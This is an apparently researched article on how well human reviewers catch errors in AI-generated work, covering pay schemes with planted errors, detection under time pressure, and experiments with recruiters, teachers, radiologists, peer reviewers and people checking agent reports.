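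$$R\,p\,q'(e)=c'(e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{c'(e)}{p\,q'(e)}.$$

Here $q'(e)$ is the extra detection from a little more effort, and $c'(e)$ is the extra cost of that effort. Neither depends on $p$ at a fixed level of effort. So if the AI's error rate falls by a factor of ten, the employer must pay ten times as much per correct claim to keep the reviewer working equally hard.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon formalised this problem in 2025 and named it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, their work implies that a company might reasonably delay adopting a better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Overseeing an AI takes less effort when its weaknesses are predictable, because people know where to look. If a research agent's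 errors cluster in growth calculations, a reviewer could check those and skim much of the rest.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the result to any payment rule that depends only on how many of the reviewer's answers are correct. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because a reviewer who skims will still pass nearly all of them. Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another doesn't solve it either. For a reviewer who cares only about average earnings, as the share of claims with errors, $p$, falls, pay proportional to accuracy must grow at least as fast as $1/p$, and pay under any other such rule must grow at least as fast as $\log(1/p)$. When $p$ falls from 10% to 0.1%, $1/p$ grows a hundredfold but $\log(1/p)$ only triples.

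The general result applies only if a single payment rule must sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who roughly knows the error rate can choose a rule for that rate. For example, the employer can pay a bonus only when a whole batch of claims is free of errors after review, and use larger batches as errors become rarer. Suppose careful reading catches 60% of errors, skimming catches 20%, and careful reading takes an extra dollar's worth of the reviewer's time per claim. If 1% of claims are wrong, the employer must offer 250 dollars for each correct claim to make careful reading worthwhile, or nearly 50,000 dollars for a 200-claim report. A single bonus of about 806 dollars for an error-free report has the same effect. A skimmer would earn it 20% of the time and a careful reviewer 45%, so a careful reviewer would cost the employer about 360 dollars per report on average.

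The batch bonus has two serious drawbacks. Before paying it, someone has to confirm that every claim in the batch is correct, which is the job the employer hired the reviewer to do. Even a careful reviewer would also miss the bonus more than half the time, so most people would want extra pay for the risk.

Yin and colleagues also assume that pay can't be negative, which rules out fines. In the same example, a fine of 250 dollars for each escaped error would cost a careful reviewer 200 dollars per report on average and a skimmer 400. The 200-dollar difference is just enough to pay for careful reading, and the employer could cover the expected fines with a higher salary. Few employers fine their staff, but a professional who signs a report may face a similar penalty through legal liability or a damaged reputation. The incentive problem is therefore worst for people who lose nothing when an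 error escapes.

### Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose to separate the reward for checking from the AI's own error rate. The employer deliberately makes a small share $\rho$ of the AI's answers wrong and pays a bonus $b$ for each one that the reviewer corrects. If the reviewer cares only about average earnings, their best effort satisfies

$$\rho\,b\,q'(e)=c'(e).$$

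The AI's error rate $p$ no longer appears. In the running example, an employer who plants errors in 5% of the claims would have to pay 50 dollars for each planted error caught. A 200-claim report would contain ten planted errors. A careful reviewer would catch six and earn 300 dollars, while a skimmer would catch two and earn 100.

The next table gives the average dollar cost of the bonuses for 200 claims under each scheme. It excludes the cost of planting errors and of finding out which claims are correct.

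| Error prevalence | Bonus for each correct claim | Bonus for each error-free batch | Bonus for each planted error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,800 | 350 (batches of 20 claims) | 300 |
| 1% | 49,800 | 360 (batches of 200) | 300 |
| 0.1% | 499,800 | 360 (batches of 2,000) | 300 |

The scheme depends on reviewers knowing how often the employer plants errors and what the bonus is, and responding to both as the theory predicts. Reviewers must also be unable to recognise a planted error without checking. The incentive weakens if they can partly tell which errors are planted, and it disappears if they can tell perfectly. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes that people have already corrected, since these look natural.

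The model also assumes that a reviewer never turns a correct claim into a wrong one, so there are no false alarms. Real reviewers could try to earn the bonus by flagging everything suspicious, and an employer would need to penalize false alarms to discourage this. The model also assumes that reviewers detect planted and real errors at the same rate, which is realistic only if the planted errors are of the same kinds as the agent's own mistakes.

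So far, Yin and colleagues have tested the scheme only on simulated reviewers. In some runs, these reviewers responded much less to the bonus than the employer expected, and the scheme still did better than the alternatives. But the simulated reviewers always put in more effort when the bonus rose, so the simulations can't show whether real reviewers would.

The argument also depends on the employer being unable to see how hard reviewers work. For reports this is only partly true, because software can record which sources a reviewer opened and for how long. An employer could pay reviewers directly for this recorded activity, although a reviewer can open a page without reading it.

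### Time and trust in experiments with people

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort with a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge from the CV whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone, while others received advice from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

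Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, about 19 seconds with the 85% AI, and about 30 seconds with the 75% AI. The weaker AI made them look longer, while the better one left their reading time about the same as without AI. The number of clicks to open parts of an application barely differed, so time is the only evidence of extra effort. Recruiters followed the 85% AI's advice in about 74% of cases and the 75% AI's advice in about 53%.

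The evidence that a better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. Recruiters were right 72% of the time without AI, about 74% with the 85%-accurate AI and about 75% with the 75%-accurate AI, and the gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a second measure that also accounted for their confidence, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Dell'Acqua reports time, reliance and overall accuracy, but not the share of the AI's errors that recruiters caught.

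Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that a recruiter who copied every answer from the 85%-accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time, well above what recruiters achieved with it. By that standard, the recruiters overrode the AI too often. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI more warmly and gave it a higher accuracy figure, so either the wording or the figure could have changed people's behaviour. He expects the difference in time to replicate but doubts that the difference in accuracy would.

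These recruiters had only their own reading of a CV to go on when they overrode the AI, and a CV often gave little indication of mathematical ability. A report reviewer can usually settle the question by opening the cited source, so overriding the AI should do less harm in report review if the reviewer has checked the source first.

Trust may also adjust too slowly when an AI's reliability changes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts were wrong. The participants then wrote their own prompts and bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

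Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the observed rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Those bids drop by 20 cents, while the real bids dropped by 6. People had some reason for caution, since ten attempts are a small sample and their own prompts could also fail. Errors on simple diagrams did not discourage people significantly more than errors on complex ones. The study measured only reliance, because participants did not have to find errors in the tool's output.

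A larger experiment did measure how much of an error people left uncorrected. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work already scored 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had. The score was always wrong by three points, because the student deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Teachers could work out the correct score from a list beside the work that showed whether each of the five answers was correct.

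When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it chose marks that were an average of 1.38 points from the fair score, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, region and background, the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the score was too generous, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise, but an analysis of both versions together also found that the label mattered more for harsh scores.

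Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is doubtful because they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the marks may have influenced the ratings.

Each teacher saw only one score, so the experiment shows the effect of an AI label but not of an AI's track record. It also didn't measure how closely teachers looked. For report review, the large errors that remained under both labels may matter more than the difference in error between the labels. Even with the answers marked for them, teachers left roughly half of the three-point error in place when the score was too harsh, and more than half when it was too generous.

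### When checking less is a mistake

It usually makes sense to check a better tool less. In the pay example, careful reading costs an extra dollar per claim. Preventing one escaped error this way costs $250 if 1% of claims are wrong, and $2,500 if 0.1% are wrong. Skimming is the better choice when an escaped error does less damage than it costs to prevent. Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, which models a worker with limited time and many projects. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it accurately spends less effort on each project and completes more of them, and total output rises.

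Checking less is a mistake when the reviewer trusts the AI more than it deserves. Suppose a missed error would cause $1,000 of damage, and the reviewer believes that 0.1% of claims are wrong when 1% are. The reviewer will skim, although careful reading would be well worth it. In Qi and Wang's model, such overconfidence can make total output fall as the AI improves.

The belief that AI reports contain few errors can sustain itself. Suppose a 200-claim report contains two errors on average. A reviewer who skims and catches 20% of errors will find an average of 0.4 per report. Unless they allow for what they missed, they will conclude that only 0.2% of claims are wrong, rather than 1%, which seems to justify more skimming. Qi and Wang cite a related theoretical result by De Véricourt and Gurkan (2026), who found that people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they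 are, partly because they explore too little.

People sometimes trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that AI assistance did not improve their performance on average. The recruiters who overrode an AI that was right almost every time made the same mistake. An employer therefore can't assume that reviewers need to be more suspicious. Some may need to trust the agent more on routine claims and spend the time they save on the difficult ones.

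Checking less can also be sensible for a reviewer but bad for the people harmed by missed errors. A wrong mark hurts the student more than the teacher, and a false claim in an investment memo may cost the client far more than the analyst. If 1% of claims are wrong, careful reading is worthwhile overall once a missed error does $250 of damage. A reviewer who knows this error rate but bears only a tenth of the damage has no selfish reason to read carefully until the total damage per error reaches $2,500. Telling this reviewer the agent's true error rate won't help, because they already know it. The employer would have to change what the reviewer gains from checking or loses from missing an error.

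## How detection falls when reviewers have less time

Even a reviewer motivated to read carefully can run out of time. The report may arrive an hour before the meeting where it will be used, or a manager may allow twenty minutes per report. Search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, provides a simple curve relating review time to the number of errors missed.

### The detection curve

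Suppose a section of a report contains one wrong figure. As long as the reviewer hasn't found it, assume that the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same, however long they have already looked. The chance of finding the error within $V$ minutes is then

$$s(V)=1-e^{-V/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes this curve from Koopman's 1946 work on search and applies it to people checking AI drafts. If $\kappa$ is 10 minutes, a 30-minute review catches 95% of such errors, a 10-minute review 63% and a 5-minute review 39%.

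The reviewer finds most errors early: out of 100, 63 in the first ten minutes, 23 in the next ten and 9 in the ten after that. Halving the time raises the miss rate from $m$ to $\sqrt{m}$, so a reviewer who misses 5% of errors would miss 22% in half the time, and one who misses 37% would miss 61%.

A constant chance of finding an error each minute implies that the reviewer never has a better idea of where to look next and never finishes checking. Real reviewers can start with the riskiest claims, and they can finish because a report has a finite number of claims. A reviewer who compares every number with its source and notices every mismatch will find all the wrong numbers.

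Lijo tested the curve in October 2026 with AI reviewers instead of people. A Claude model checked short briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings, one of which Lijo had made wrong. When the model could look up zero, one, three or nine lines of the companies' statements, it caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the errors. The best-fitting exponential curve predicts about 28%, 62% and 95% for one, three and nine lookups. Returns diminished, as the curve predicts, though it fitted only modestly better than a straight line. Its prediction for nine lookups was too low because they were enough to check every figure.

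More time helps only with errors that the reviewer is able to recognise. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* makes this point about scans: its list of causes includes a radiologist who doesn't know enough to recognise the finding. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks that operating cash flow and free cash flow are the same thing can compare a memo with the filing all afternoon and still pass the claim. If the reviewer can recognise only a share $g$ of the errors, the curve becomes

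$$s(V)=g\,(1-e^{-V/\kappa}).$$

With $g=0.7$ and the same $\kappa$, 30 minutes of checking catches 67% of errors, and no amount of extra time gets past 70%.

Errors also differ in how long they take to find. If half take 2 minutes on average and the other half take 30, a 10-minute review catches 64% of them, almost the same as before, but this includes 99% of the easy errors and only 28% of the hard ones. A 30-minute review catches 82% overall instead of 95%. Cutting a review short would mostly miss errors that take longer to find, such as dropped qualifiers. The reviewer would still correct nearly as many wrong dates as in a longer review, so the review might look just as thorough.

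### Radiologists reading at double speed

Researchers have to control review time to measure how shortening it affects error detection. *The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) describes a 2015 pilot study in which Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues did this with five radiologists reading CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. At their normal pace, the radiologists averaged 10 minutes and 9 seconds per scan. Each then read 12 scans at that pace and 12 others of similar complexity in half the time. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 readings to 16 in 60.

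The detection curve gives the same increase if radiologists normally miss about 14% of important findings, but with so few misses, many other values would also fit. Five of the 16 misses at the faster speed were in the simplest scans, so hurried readers miss more than just the subtle findings.

Two of the five radiologists made more mistakes than the others at both speeds, so the result depends heavily on a few people. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that Muroff and Berlin warn against generalising from studies with so few radiologists and scans. The radiologists also had to double their speed suddenly, and might have done better with practice at that pace.

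Studies of how long radiologists chose to spend on scans have mixed results. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, an analysis of bowel scans, radiologists who spent longer on scans they called normal found more polyps, but 16% more time was associated with only a 1% higher detection rate. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a small study in which CT scans with reporting errors had taken an average of 25.8 minutes and comparison scans 25.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes a study in which errors were associated with longer reading times.

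Extra time could still help despite these findings. A difficult scan takes longer to read and also causes more mistakes, which can hide the benefit of looking longer. Extra time can also seem more helpful than it is, because careful people may both work slowly and notice more. The programmers who caught silent errors also took longer over their tasks, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

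### Inspection speed in software

Software teams have for decades recorded the speed of their reviews, which often follow a method that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s. As Panko (2007) explains in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, inspectors first study a piece of code alone, then go through it line by line in a meeting. The code's author fixes the errors, and someone checks the fixes. Fagan recommended studying about 100 lines an hour beforehand, and at most 200, then covering about 125 lines an hour in the meeting, and at most 250.

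Panko collects several studies in which faster inspections found fewer errors per line. In Russell's study, inspectors found 3.7 errors per 100 lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5 at 450 and 0.8 at 750. They found roughly six errors an hour at every pace, as one would expect if time was the main limit. In Basili and Perricone's, the rate fell from 1.6 errors per 100 lines at 50 lines an hour to 0.6 at 200.

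These figures don't show what share of the errors the inspectors caught, because nobody knows how many errors each piece of code contained. Code with many errors could also explain part of the pattern, because a team that stops to discuss each error it finds covers fewer lines an hour.

Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, directly measured the share of all eventually discovered errors that were found in review. The data came from programmers on a training course who reviewed their own work. For C programs, those who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer found 67% of the errors in their designs, while those who went faster found 48%. For code, the figures were about 52% and 42%. These figures exclude errors that were never discovered, so the true detection rates were probably lower.

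Programmers who review slowly might find more errors because they are more able. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) accounted for ability in an analysis of 371 programs in one data set and 246 in another, and review speed still mattered. But the programmers chose their own speed, and whether they kept to the limit explained less than 5% of the variation in Paulk's detection rates, so slowing down doesn't guarantee a good review.

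Some inspection records show no clear benefit from the recommended pace. In 162 Fagan-style inspections at a company with many other quality controls, Paulk found that fast inspections caught 72% of errors and those at the recommended pace caught 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) shows that NASA inspections covering the recommended number of pages an hour found 13.8 defects on average, against 6.5 for the rest. But in the data from 1995 onwards, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1. The comparison also grouped inspections that were too slow with those that were too fast.

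*A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the best inspection rate for documents at about one 300-word page an hour, with a range from 0.2 to 1.8 pages. A report with 200 claims of 25 words each would fill about 17 pages and take 17 hours to inspect, or about nine hours at the fastest rate in that range. A one-hour review would be 17 times as fast as the recommended rate. That rate comes from software development, where an error in a specification can spread through a whole program, so it may be too slow for many research reports. How much time is worth spending depends on how much harm a missed error could do.

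### Deadlines when people have AI advice

A reviewer in a hurry could also rely more on the AI. Two experiments from 2024 tested how people use AI advice under time pressure.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside them. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. Without AI, the countdown raised the average deviation from the truth from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, it rose from 11.7 to 12.2, which could be chance. Across both rounds, time pressure had no significant effect.

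The countdown made the experts move closer to the AI's estimates. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), their average rose from 0.49 to 0.55. This shift can help or harm, depending on whether the AI is right.

To measure the harm, the researchers counted cases in which an expert had correctly judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of an image, then switched to the wrong side of that threshold after wrong AI advice. There were 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more common. It may have made the errors larger, because the final estimates in these cases were 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But the errors varied so widely that, with 19 cases in each condition, this difference could easily be chance.

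Time pressure doesn't strengthen every bias. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the same design to study confirmation bias, here meaning accepting wrong AI advice because it matched one's own earlier mistake. This bias appeared weaker under the countdown, even though overall reliance on the AI rose. Earlier studies also disagree about reliance. One from 2008 found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, while a later one found that they relied on it less.

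In the other 2024 experiment, from Haduong and Smith's *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers answered, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Normally each correct answer earned 50 cents. In one part of the experiment a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, and in another the workers earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

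The 30-second limit slightly lowered accuracy. It did the most harm when the AI's verdict came with a written explanation. In that case, workers became worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. They also rushed more than they had to, using only about 20 of the 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money instead made workers spend 40% longer on their first answer, but their accuracy hardly changed. People working alone get only about 55% of these reviews right, so most of them probably don't know what a fake looks like, which may be why the extra time didn't help much.

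In simpler tasks, people are well known to make more mistakes when they hurry. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* finds this trade-off between speed and accuracy across experiments that set time limits for people searching for shapes, letters and items in X-ray images. The effect of a deadline on trust in AI is much less certain. Both 2024 experiments let people form their own view before they saw the AI's. A report reviewer usually reads the AI's claim before forming a view, so a deadline could do more harm in report review than it did in these experiments.

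### Fatigue over long sessions

Spending more hours on a report might not help if the reviewer gets tired, but NASA records don't support Fagan's advice to limit inspection meetings to two hours. Shull and Seaman found that meetings of more than two hours turned up 23.6 defects on average, against 7.1 in shorter ones. The longer meetings also turned up more defects per page, though fewer per hour of effort. Tiredness could explain the lower hourly rate, but so could the diminishing returns that the detection curve predicts even without tiredness. Only 36 inspections ran over two hours, and some of those may have been several shorter meetings added together.

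Hospital data are also mixed. Yee's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports on a 2022 study that linked busy shifts to more errors reading brain and spine scans. Radiologists on a busy shift may be more tired, but they also have less time for each scan.

*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* compares errors in which radiologists overlooked a finding with errors in which they saw it but misjudged it. Overlooked findings came later in the shift than misjudged ones, on average at the 24th scan rather than the 18th, and when radiologists were reading faster. This fits the idea that tired people overlook more. But the study only compared two kinds of error, so it doesn't show that errors overall become more common late in a shift.

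Night work, another test of tiredness, made no clear difference to how often radiologists' reports needed correction in one hospital. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, which covered 14 junior radiologists, 25.1% of emergency reports needed correction after day shifts and 21.9% after night shifts. Case difficulty may have differed between day and night, and whoever corrected the night reports may have been less thorough.

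The case for a strict two-hour limit is therefore weak. A reviewer will probably find fewer errors in the third hour than in the first, but stopping at two hours would leave those errors in the report.

### When errors are rare and time is short

People give up a search sooner when errors are rare, so a deadline may not reduce detection much further if they would have stopped before it. For example, a reviewer with a $\kappa$ of 10 minutes might search for 12 minutes if errors were common but only 5 if they were rare. A six-minute limit would cut this reviewer's detection rate from 70% to 45% when errors are common, but leave it at 39% when they are rare. However, the hotel-review workers stopped well before their limit, so a deadline might also shorten searches that would have ended before it.

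Lijo shows that believing errors are rare can greatly reduce checking, at least for an AI reviewer. When 30% of drafts contained an error and the reviewer knew this, it missed no wrong figures. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the 40. It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, so the misses came entirely from looking up less.

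For claims that call for more judgment, a deadline could reduce detection much more when errors are rare. The reviewer has less time to gather evidence on each claim, which lowers their sensitivity, $d'$. If each minute adds an equal amount of independent evidence, $d'$ grows with the square root of the time spent. The table applies this to a reviewer who has a $d'$ of 4 with ample time, considers a miss as bad as a false alarm, and always uses the best cut-off.

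| Time per claim | Miss rate when 50% of claims are wrong | Miss rate when 1% of claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | 2% | 20% |
| Half | 8% | 58% |
| A quarter | 16% | 90% |

Halving the review time raises the miss rate by about 6 percentage points when errors are common and by about 39 when they are rare. In the rare case, the odds are 99 to 1 that a claim is correct, and a hurried check seldom produces strong enough evidence to overcome them. The difference between the two cases would disappear if a miss counted 99 times as much as a false alarm.

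None of the time-pressure experiments above tested this prediction, because each kept the share of errors fixed while changing the time. Lijo varied the number of lookups and the error rate in separate experiments. Even for visual search, *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* described the combination as underexplored in January 2026. A direct test for research reports would give reviewers either 20 or 60 minutes to check the same report, with either 2 or 20 planted errors.

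## What reviewers caught in studies with known errors

Researchers have run simpler versions of that test for decades. They plant errors in written work, give it to reviewers and count how many errors the reviewers find. The early studies used medical papers, and newer ones use AI output, including deep research reports.

### Planted errors in medical papers

In 1998, Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious manuscript full of major and minor errors to 203 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* (KevinMD, 2013). The same year, a team at the medical journal *BMJ* added eight weaknesses to a paper already accepted for publication and sent it to 420 reviewers. In the 221 reports that came back, reviewers commented on about two of the eight on average (Godlee, 1998, *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*). None spotted more than five (*The Peer Review Process*, 2024).

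*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in its methods. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29–33%.

These counts probably understate what reviewers noticed. One reviewer in the eight-error test later wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted. Someone who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to list everything else. But this can't explain all the misses, because the reviewers who did not reject Schroter's papers reported fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation,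 a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

Training reviewers helped only slightly. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) describes a trial with 418 reviewers in which trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. It rates this evidence as low-certainty. ASAPbio notes that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers spent no longer on each paper but were more likely to recommend rejection, so they may have found more errors partly because they were more willing to criticise.

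Experience may not help reviewers much. KevinMD describes an analysis of 2,856 reviews by 308 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, in which experience, academic rank and formal training in statistics did not significantly predict better reviews. But the analysis used the journal's own quality scores and did not count the errors reviewers caught.

A knowledgeable reader can often spot a flaw in a trial's methods or a faulty inference in an AI report without opening another document, but catching a citation error requires looking something up. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, describes a study of 2.5 million papers that found fabricated references in about 2,800 biomedical ones, or roughly one paper in 900. Of these, 246 had three or more. Most of the flagged papers had presumably been through peer review. Journals had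 retracted or corrected only 1.6% of them, and none of the corrections dealt with the references.

Anyone can catch a fabricated reference by searching for its title, so these were probably published because nobody looked them up. The study doesn't provide a miss rate, however, because there was no way to count the fabricated references that reviewers caught before publication.

### Specialists checking AI reports in their own field

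In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test of human reviewers. They recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in their specialties and asked each to write six research questions. Deep research agents from OpenAI and Google and an open-source agent wrote reports on these questions. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The reports covered five fields, including control theory, education and public health.

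For each report, the students judged about 40 sentences that the researchers had selected as important or likely to be wrong. A sentence passed only if evidence in the wider literature supported every part of it. The students earned about $30 an hour on average and knew they had to pass hidden tests in the material to receive full pay.

About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests. The researchers created wrong claims by altering genuine sentences from reports, using the kinds of error that research agents had made in a pilot study. Some of the altered sentences cited an invented reference or credited a finding to the wrong source. Others reversed cause and effect, merged separate facts into a misleading statement, or dropped a qualifier. The researchers only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong, which is much easier than checking a claim from scratch. For the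 correct claims, they picked narrow statements with a citation, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person confirmed that the source supported each one.

Working without AI help, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence in their answers. About a month after the study's last round, the researchers showed the students the hidden claims and explained how they had made them. The students agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers. People may agree more readily once told the answer, but this suggests that most of the students' mistakes came from missing errors they could recognise once shown, not from real disagreement about the evidence.

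The 60.8% is an accuracy score, not a detection rate. If a share $p$ of the claims is wrong, and a reviewer has detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,d+(1-p)(1-f).$$

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were wrong and 23 were correct. A student who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, but the students scored 60.8%, which corresponds to 87 right answers. If they accepted all 23 correct claims, they caught 64 of the 120 wrong ones, or 53%. If they rejected all 23, they caught 87 of the wrong ones, or 73%. The detection rate lies between these limits, probably in the lower half, because specialists are unlikely to have rejected most of the correct claims, which were simple and well supported.

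An accuracy score is also a poor guide to how the same reviewer would do with a different mix of claims. Reviewers at the lower and upper limits would both have scored 60.8% on the hidden claims. If only 1% of claims were wrong, the reviewer at the lower limit, with a detection rate of 53% and no false alarms, would have an accuracy of 99.5%, and the one at the upper limit, who rejects every correct claim, would be below 1%.

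These students had far more time than most reviewers. The project used more than 400 hours of expert time on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including later rounds in which the students judged AI checkers' verdicts. Someone who reviews a 200-claim report in an hour has 18 seconds per claim. The students also knew their subjects unusually well. In the pilot study, specialists in one area of language model research were often slower and less accurate when they checked a report on a neighbouring area. Attention also faded over long sessions.

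But the sentences were harder than average, because the researchers chose risky ones and planted errors that resembled an agent's own. Also, only five students seem to have taken part, since the test covered 15 reports and each student chose three. One unusually careful or careless student could therefore have changed the result considerably.

### How a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

Many agents also provide a log of their searches and actions, which could help a reviewer see where an answer went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

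In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks and checked its work as they normally would. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The agent and participant together got this wrong in ten of twelve completed attempts. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

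Participants found the full log long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter summary formats. One showed the agent's steps as a flowchart. Another explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots of the evidence. The third was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, along with the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and two of the three answers shown with each format were wrong.

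Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart summary, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. On some questions, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as correct, so these rates include cases where people doubted an answer without finding the error.

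When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". In the aquarium task, for example, a sensible plan is to look up the price of each ticket, multiply by the number of visits and compare the total with the price of the passes. The plan is just as sensible if the agent guessed the child's ticket price instead of finding it. Checking the plan shows that the method could produce a right answer, but not whether the agent carried out each step correctly. A flowchart makes it easier to accept a wrong answer because of a sensible plan, since it shows the plan and leaves out most of the detail.

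Visible evidence could mislead participants in the same way. One accepted a wrong answer because there was "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others missed screenshots or believed they had checked everything when they hadn't. A participant noted that citations direct readers to the sources the agent chose, which makes it hard to notice what other sources would have shown. A research report with a clear method section and a citation after every sentence could create false confidence for the same reasons.

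But participants also used the process to find errors, so hiding it isn't a good solution. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, which the question required. Participants went back to the original log more often with the checklist than with the other summaries, and some found it confusing that the checklist separated the requirements from the steps.

The final study therefore combined the checklist with the log. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The following counts can be worked out from the published percentages and averages:

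| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a correct answer (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

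The new display did not help participants catch more errors. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that people were more confident when they missed an error is slightly stronger, although the confidence interval for that increase also comes close to zero.

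With the original display, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have used their confidence to decide which answers to check again. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence no longer helped identify wrong answers.

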